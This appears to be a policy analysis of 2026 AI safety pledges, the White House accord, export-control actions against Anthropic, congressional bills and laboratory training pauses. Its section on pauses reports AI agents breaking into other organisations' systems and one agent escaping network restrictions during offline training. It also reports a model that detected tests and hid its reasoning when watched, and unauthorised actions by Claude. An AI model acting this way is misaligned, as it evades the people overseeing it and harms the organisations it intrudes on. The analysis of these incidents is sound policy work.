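Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only 17 per cent fits its company scores. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

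Some of the high scores mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to sell them. All 16 also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only seven showed that they used any forum to share information about risks.

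The low scores are also hard to interpret. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company with excellent defences against theft has good reasons not to describe them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on every question about weight security, so the others could probably say more.

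The bigger difficulty is that the study didn't measure how much companies changed their behaviour after signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the highest scores may reflect the least change. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after signing, partly to show whether they have done anything they wouldn't have done otherwise.

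### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company made a much more checkable promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
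| July and August 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By METR's count in March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not in that count | The other eight signatories, including Mistral and Samsung |

Eleven of the 20 published something on time, if xAI's draft counts. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

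The pledge can't have caused the first three frameworks, which came before it. But it probably affected when the February group published. Over the previous 17 months, a new framework had appeared about once every three or four months, and then six appeared in eight days. Some of these companies might have written one later in 2025 anyway, because the EU's duties for the most capable models began that August. If so, the pledge may have brought publication forward by only a few months.

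There is much less evidence that the pledge changed how companies developed models. Each company chose its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a framework was good enough, so a company could meet the deadline with a few vague pages instead of a detailed plan.

The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This later-stage obligation would have been far more burdensome than publishing a document. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. The Seoul text gave governments no procedure for objecting when a company did this or for deciding whether it had broken the pledge.

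### The accord of September 2026

The third round came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It also came five weeks before the midterm elections, when more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI rules.

Meta, which would have to follow the accord, wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that it came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

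President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, although both companies had joined the first two rounds.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control:

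1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
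4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. It describes what companies "should" do, and it had no penalties and, at first, no dates. The most the text says about a later stage is that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

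### The dates announced in December

On 3 December the government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. The table combines the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) with wording from the White House statement, as reported by CNA.

| Step | Deadline | Wording |
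|---|---|---|
| Internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to "form" |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to "hire" |
| Roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed to announce |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed to having in place" |
| Meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to have" |

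The board meeting commitment has the weakest wording, which is odd, since a meeting is easier to arrange than a set of technical standards. Perhaps some of the companies do not yet have a suitable committee. A company could miss this date without breaking the commitment, as long as it had tried to meet it.

The wording is firmest for the minimum standards, but each company seems to set its own. A company could make sure it meets the deadline by writing standards that describe what it already does.

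The duty on internal teams became easier to meet between September and December. The accord called on companies to empower a team, whereas the December statement has them form one. The change matters because most large developers already have safety teams, but the power of those teams varies. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and found it only for Google and Inflection.

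Companies must announce a plan for the controls in December and have minimum standards for them in January, but the White House set no date by which the controls must work or the auditors must finish. An auditor hired on 31 December might wait a month for agreed standards to audit against, and the board committee could hold its first review before receiving any findings.

### What is new for each company

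All the signatories except Meta and Nvidia had already accepted similar commitments in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Under that chapter, a company assigns oversight of severe risks to a board committee or similar body, makes particular staff responsible for monitoring those risks, and checks that its risk management works. It also brings in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission can fine a company that breaches the legal duties behind the Code, which makes the European promise considerably stronger than the American one.

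| Company | Before the accord | What the accord seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had promised independent evaluators; METR had reviewed parts of its risk reports | An auditor for its controls in general, not only for certain reports |
| OpenAI | Had promised independent evaluators; set up a board safety committee in 2024 | A deadline for hiring an auditor, and perhaps a wider role for one |
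| Google | Had signed the EU Code and published a safety framework | A dated promise to hire an auditor |
| SpaceX | xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter | The same, plus a board review at the parent company |
| Meta | Had a safety framework but refused the EU Code | A promise of outside audits and board review |
| Nvidia | Had a safety framework but had not signed the Code | The same as Meta, though its main business is chips |

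The accord therefore probably requires the most of Meta and Nvidia. Yet their chief executives did the most to promote it, even though Meta had refused stronger terms from the EU a year earlier. They may have been willing to accept outside auditors all along and objected only to a regulator that could fine them, or they may expect the audits to be undemanding.

Even the promise to hire an auditor may soon overlap with law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois has legislated for safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. If a company would soon have needed an auditor in Illinois anyway, it has only promised to hire one earlier.

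The baseline for the other items is less certain. A company that sells its models to banks and governments probably has some written standards for its controls, and several boards were presumably discussing safety after the summer's break-ins. It would be evidence of depth if a company created a team or committee it had not already planned, or gave an auditor access it had refused to others.

### What the auditors can see and do

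The published text has auditors report to the company's board committee but doesn't specify what they may examine. They might read the model's training records, interview staff and run their own tests, or they might only read documents the company has prepared. Each company can settle this in a private contract.

According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, companies can choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company that dislikes an auditor's conclusions could presumably hire a different one the following year.

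If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure it gets fixed. The accord sets no deadline for this and does not require the company to tell the government, warn customers or delay a release. A conscientious committee might do all of this anyway, but its directors would be weighing a private report against the cost of holding back a product, and nobody outside would know they faced that choice.

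When METR reviewed Anthropic, it could publish its criticisms, even though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. An auditor under the accord may not be able to publish its criticisms. But an auditor who promises confidentiality might get to see more, and some problems are easier to fix before rivals and hackers learn of them.

### Who can check, and what a breach costs

Outsiders can be sure of checking only one of the five December items, the roadmap, because the companies have promised to announce it. The companies will probably announce the auditors and teams too, since these make good publicity. The minimum standards and the board meeting are internal, so a company could report completing both without showing anyone the standards or the minutes.

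On enforcement, Trump said the companies are "going to be policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. They have some reason to, because a careless rival can damage the whole industry. But they can't see one another's controls, and a company that accuses a rival invites questions about its own. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which might help. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings also carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

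No item carries a stated penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman is on the task force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so in principle it could act against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

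A company that openly ignored the accord might also anger the White House, which has other powers over it and buys a lot of technology. That is probably enough to make all six hire an auditor, since an audit costs little compared with what they spend on models. It seems unlikely to make any of them withhold a profitable model because of a confidential finding.

The dates are also easy to move. The task force and the companies set them in one meeting and could change them in another, whereas the EU had to publish a proposal and hold a vote to postpone its high-risk duties. It is mostly up to each company to say whether it has met a date, at least until an official asks for proof. As of 6 December, neither date had arrived.

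### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this is a start", and supporters can point to earlier pledges that led to binding rules. Three months after the first companies promised the Biden administration they would test their models, the administration's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

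The signatories of the Seoul pledge promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act legally require the largest developers to do so. A company that has already written a framework has little to lose from such a law, and may gain if its rivals have to do the same work. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

The 2026 accord may help in a similar way. Administration officials had distrusted outside evaluators, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience", but the president has now signed a document that recommends such evaluators. Crowell & Moring find many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. A signatory that has hired an outside evaluator should find it harder to argue that outside evaluation is unworkable. Within ten weeks, the accord also gained dates, which the 2023 commitments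 mostly lacked.

Critics see the accord as a way to avoid law. Eastland describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, and Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. In May 2026, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with an earlier White House effort. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) explains that they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Speaker Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg led to the accord, has considerable control over which bills the House votes on. He told reporters that an earlier House report on AI legislation was out of date and that consensus was "elusive".

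A company that signs a pledge to prevent a law might still make the law easier to pass, for instance by showing that audits are affordable. The record of the earlier rounds is therefore better evidence of a pledge's effect than the company's motive is.

The federal record favours the critics. More than three years after the companies promised to act until regulation arrived, Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced models. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The voluntary commitments formally survived, as Wang and colleagues note, but they could not keep the reporting duty in force. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) identifies some continuity between the 2023 pledges and Trump's June 2026 order on government access to new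 models, though that arrangement is also officially voluntary.

This doesn't show that the pledges prevented a law. Congress failed to agree on many other technology questions in the same period, and might have passed nothing even without them. California, New York and the EU passed binding rules despite the pledges, so voluntary promises evidently don't stop legislators who want to act.

The pledges may have had more influence on what the laws contain. Lawmakers in both states considered stronger rules, but California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and New York removed its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Many of the remaining requirements were close to what companies had already promised to do: publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Both laws added penalties, and California's also protects whistleblowers, but neither can stop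 a release that the company's own framework allows.

If Congress eventually codifies the accord, it may do the same. The easiest law to pass would require an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, because the companies would already have them. It would be useful if it also gave auditors a right to see evidence and a duty to report serious findings to the government. The companies haven't yet agreed to those parts, so they would probably resist them most.

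The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October. That would be around 1 February 2027, just after the second set of deadlines. Trump has also mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but he has not named its members or explained what it could do.

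## US government testing before release: voluntary rules backed by other powers

Four months before the White House accord, the Trump administration set up another voluntary arrangement, under which companies can let the government test new AI models before release. But within a month, the government had used powers from outside the arrangement to force two models off the market and persuade a second company to restrict the launch of its newest ones.

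### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier version, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The final order shortened the testing period from a proposed 90 days to 30, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes.

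The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns hacking. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The developer also works with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

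Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, so the order doesn't stop an agency from using another law to similar effect.

### From the export controls to GPT-5.6

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Even a service for Americans alone would have been hard to run, because some of the employees who maintain the models are foreign nationals (Council on Foreign Relations, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI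 Governance*).

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters without proposing a rule or inviting public comment, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export-control specialist Chris McGuire explained on ChinaTalk that the authority also covers foreigners inside the United States, under what the law calls a deemed export. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

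The reason for the order is disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations gives two possible explanations. Anthropic may have shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, or the administration may have been escalating its quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the order to security fears, while Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the quarrel was the cause. The difference matters to other developers because better safeguards can address a security concern but would do little to settle a quarrel with the administration.

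On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to this under pressure from the administration. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company reserving the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* criticises the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing the controls and no standard for other developers.

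### Access, reports and approval

Government testing can require a developer to give officials access to a model, report the results of its own tests, or wait for approval before release. Only the approval requirement directly limits what the developer can release.

Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch and spends that time on its own tests. Giving the government access for the last 30 days would not delay the launch. If the developer had planned to launch after 10 days, 30 days of access would delay it by 20. After the 30 days, the developer could still release the model, whatever the government had found.

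A reporting duty, such as the one in President Biden's 2023 order, works in much the same way, since a developer can report an alarming result and release the model anyway. Under an approval duty, the developer cannot release the model until an official agrees, so a slow agency holds the company up. If the duty is only to give access or report, a slow agency may miss its chance to influence the release.

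Access and reports can affect a release indirectly, by giving evidence to someone with the power to stop it. The text of the June framework calls only for access, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a federal institute test their models, so the written duty probably added little for them. But OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 was much closer to waiting for approval.

### Is this a licensing system?

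In October 2026, Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which describes the result as licensing in practice because the government has shown that it can remove one model and hold back another, even though the order disclaims any licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

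The argument depends on which power the government relied on. With Anthropic it used export control, and Commerce could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the June order. With OpenAI it only made a request, but Anthropic's models were still unavailable at the time, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that a threat of unknown length can be more persuasive than one with a published limit. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and a limited release would postpone those earnings by 14 days, at a cost of $140 million. If refusing could lead to a 19-day ban, costing $190 million, a company that cared only about money would comply if it thought the chance of a ban was above 74 per cent. If it feared a 90-day ban, costing $900 million, it would comply at anything above 16 per cent.

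The government could probably use this power against most American developers. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the GPT-5.6 episode as evidence that Anthropic was not a special case. Any developer with foreign customers or engineers is exposed, including all the large ones. The power is weaker against a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since a letter to the developer can't retrieve the copies. It also doesn't stop a Chinese company from offering its own model abroad, and RANE warns that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals win foreign customers.

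It is less clear whether a court would uphold Commerce's action. Commerce relied on export-control law, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency. A developer would probably have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and how far the First Amendment protects AI models is unsettled. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in a statute, but that argument is about the June order.

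Courts have already disagreed about another action against Anthropic, its designation as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judges may therefore defer to the government on security but still object if they think it is punishing a critic.

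The government's case would be strongest if it could point to a particular foreign threat, and weakest if Commerce used export controls as a general approval system for sales to Americans, because the law concerns foreigners. The June order stopped domestic sales only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. A developer that could verify nationality and had enough American staff to run the model could in principle obey such an order and keep selling to Americans.

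"Licensing in practice" therefore seems to describe fairly what happened to OpenAI in June, and perhaps what other large developers now expect. But an ordinary licensing system has published conditions, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In the Small Wars Journal summary, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. This makes it hard to say what the system requires of developers, other than to avoid displeasing the administration.

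### What secrecy does to the assessment

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking for its release (ARI, 2026). The signatories included groups that rarely agree about regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted it to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

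There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could show attackers which methods work, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But these reasons don't apply to the length of a review, the duties of participating companies, or who can extend the deadline.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the framework includes only access, as the order suggests, or also a promise to wait. They also can't compare launch dates with companies' plans. A model may appear three weeks later than expected because the government found a serious flaw or because the developer was late. If every model appears on time, the review may be shallow, or companies may have built the 30 days into their schedules.

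The order lets the National Security Agency's director decide which models count. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot judge that decision, and the director could raise or lower the threshold without their noticing.

The letter also warns that smaller and open-source developers will find it harder to prepare for a review if only the largest companies have seen the framework, and that Congress can't easily turn the framework into law, or correct it, without knowing what it contains. An early stage can make a later one easier by producing information, as the first phase of the European carbon market did, but here most of the information stays with the government and a few companies.

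### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main ways to put government testing into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ more in which duties come first than in these provisions.

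| Bill | What comes first | What comes later | Who could postpone the later part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published information, risk plans and incident reports | Reviews by licensed outside organisations; a halt if catastrophe is imminent | Commerce, by licensing reviewers slowly or deciding that a danger isn't imminent |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator and outside evaluators | Approval before an advanced model's release | Commerce, if the duty has to wait until the regulator is ready |
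| SAFE AI Act draft | Emergency power to halt a model, almost at once | Most other measures, after 18 months | Congress, by changing the date; the regulator, by leaving optional limits unused |

The first two bills follow this order because certain things must exist before each duty can work, while the SAFE AI Act draft has an explicit delay.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Many large developers already do some version of the first three, so the outside review is more likely to change what they do. Companies choose their own auditors under the White House accord, but the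 bill's reviewers would need a government licence. The reviews couldn't begin until the Commerce Department had licensed enough reviewers, so the department could delay this stage without a change in the law.

The July version let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This condition is demanding, and the secretary would decide whether it was met. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

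Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original would have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own, while the revision would keep state laws that give people more protection. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Of the three proposals, it leaves the most to companies and their reviewers because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

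Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the administration already does. A statute would at least give companies a legal basis for the decision that they could read and challenge. Much would depend on the start date. If the requirement took effect before the regulator had enough staff, it could delay every new model, and companies would press Congress for a postponement with some justification. If it took effect only once the regulator was ready, a commerce secretary who disliked the law could postpone it by hiring slowly.

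The third and most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

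The draft would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which might rule out fully automated AI research. But it would not have to impose either requirement, so some of the most important later duties might never take effect, even if Congress never moved the date.

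Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it at the end of March 2027, they would begin at the end of September 2028. If capabilities kept advancing at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, companies would make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in three years at the old rate. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because its standards were late. But the wait would also give companies time to argue for a further delay.

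The emergency power would cover part of this gap. The government would get its strongest power first and its routine ones later, which reverses the usual order of a staged commitment. Jacobs says the power is for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), a clearer condition than any in Lutnick's letter. But for the first 18 months, the commerce secretary would have to apply that condition without the inspectors and test results that the rest of the law is supposed to provide.

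Testing before internal use could matter as much as testing before release. The Hugging Face break-in began during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model it had not released, so a rule about public releases would not have prevented it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That bill has a similar gap, because its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing.

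A new law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Companies have an obvious interest in predictable rules after what happened in June, but rules that rarely block a model can also be predictable.

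None of the three proposals had become law by 5 December, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a vote on a stronger bill more likely, but Trump opposes robust regulation and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

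## Pauses and capability limits proposed by the laboratories in late 2026

While Congress considered these bills, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work and called for industry-wide limits. Outsiders can estimate what the companies gave up by pausing, but the limits don't exist yet, and their effect depends on details the companies have mostly left open.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

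OpenAI first paused in August 2026, when it suspended reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that its largest planned run then stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might deserve a Critical rating. The company also expanded its monitoring, which raised the cost of the monitored computing by about 20 per cent.

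OpenAI said it wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before starting the largest run, but it got little. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable. It reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

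The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes. During a training exercise that was supposed to be offline, an agent got past its network restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help with the task. The automatic cut-off failed, and staff stopped the exercise by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break through the new defences itself. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different misbehaviour, but likewise reports that it was the company's second in three months.

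OpenAI set conditions for ending its pause, but no date. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably lifted at least part of the pause by then.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on the company's website that it had paused in September "to undertake safety and security work, at a real competitive cost". They did not mention the agent. This omission matters for the baseline because, at the time of the pause, OpenAI had just learned that at least one of these models could reach the internet, and its argument that they were safe to run had assumed they couldn't. Almost any company would have stopped the affected run. Stopping the other runs went further, so it is the part of the pause most likely to have depth.

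Anthropic paused some work over the summer too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) notes that some people in the industry credited both companies' pauses to a public letter the companies had endorsed. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time the companies should act before they lost control of anything.

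### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a plan for slowing AI development and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

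According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic continued small-scale research and development, and it will delay pretraining its next model again if its safeguards are not good enough in January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

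The depth of the delay is six weeks if Anthropic would otherwise have started the run on the planned day, four weeks if the run would have slipped by two weeks anyway, and zero if it would have slipped by six. Slips are common because a large run needs a finished computer cluster, tested software and clean data at the same time. The delay also covers the late-December holidays, when fewer engineers are available to fix a run that fails.

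The holidays might explain a week or two, but hardly six. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Anthropic therefore made the decision before the November start date, so it was not just relabelling a delay that had already happened, though it could have expected one. A depth of four to six weeks seems most likely, but nothing public rules out zero.

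A six-week pause may delay the finished model by less than six weeks if research continues in the meantime. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic treats as normal, six weeks of research would reduce the computation needed for the same model by about 12 per cent. A twelve-week training run would then finish about ten days sooner, and the model would arrive about four and a half weeks late. Research would shorten the delay less if some researchers moved to safety work.

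*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic has held models back for longer. Tech Trenches recounts that Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, which Amodei later said had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. The new pause also took nothing away from customers in the short run, since Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November.

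Hardly anyone outside the company can confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches says, outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see when the run begins. The prospectus is some evidence for the delay, because misleading investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, could check both dates if allowed to see the plans. However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not given evaluators all the promised access.

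### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe for internal use. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each new model first.

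The time a company loses by waiting to use a new model depends on how much faster that model would make research, because the company can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait loses a little over two days, since the work done in those 14 days would have taken 11.7 days with the new model.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
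|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old speed | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A 14-day wait probably requires little of Anthropic today, but it becomes more demanding as models get better at research. Nobody has to declare that a threshold has been met for this to happen, which is an advantage over Anthropic's twice-revised threshold for automated research. The wait also delays the most progress when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when the danger is greatest.

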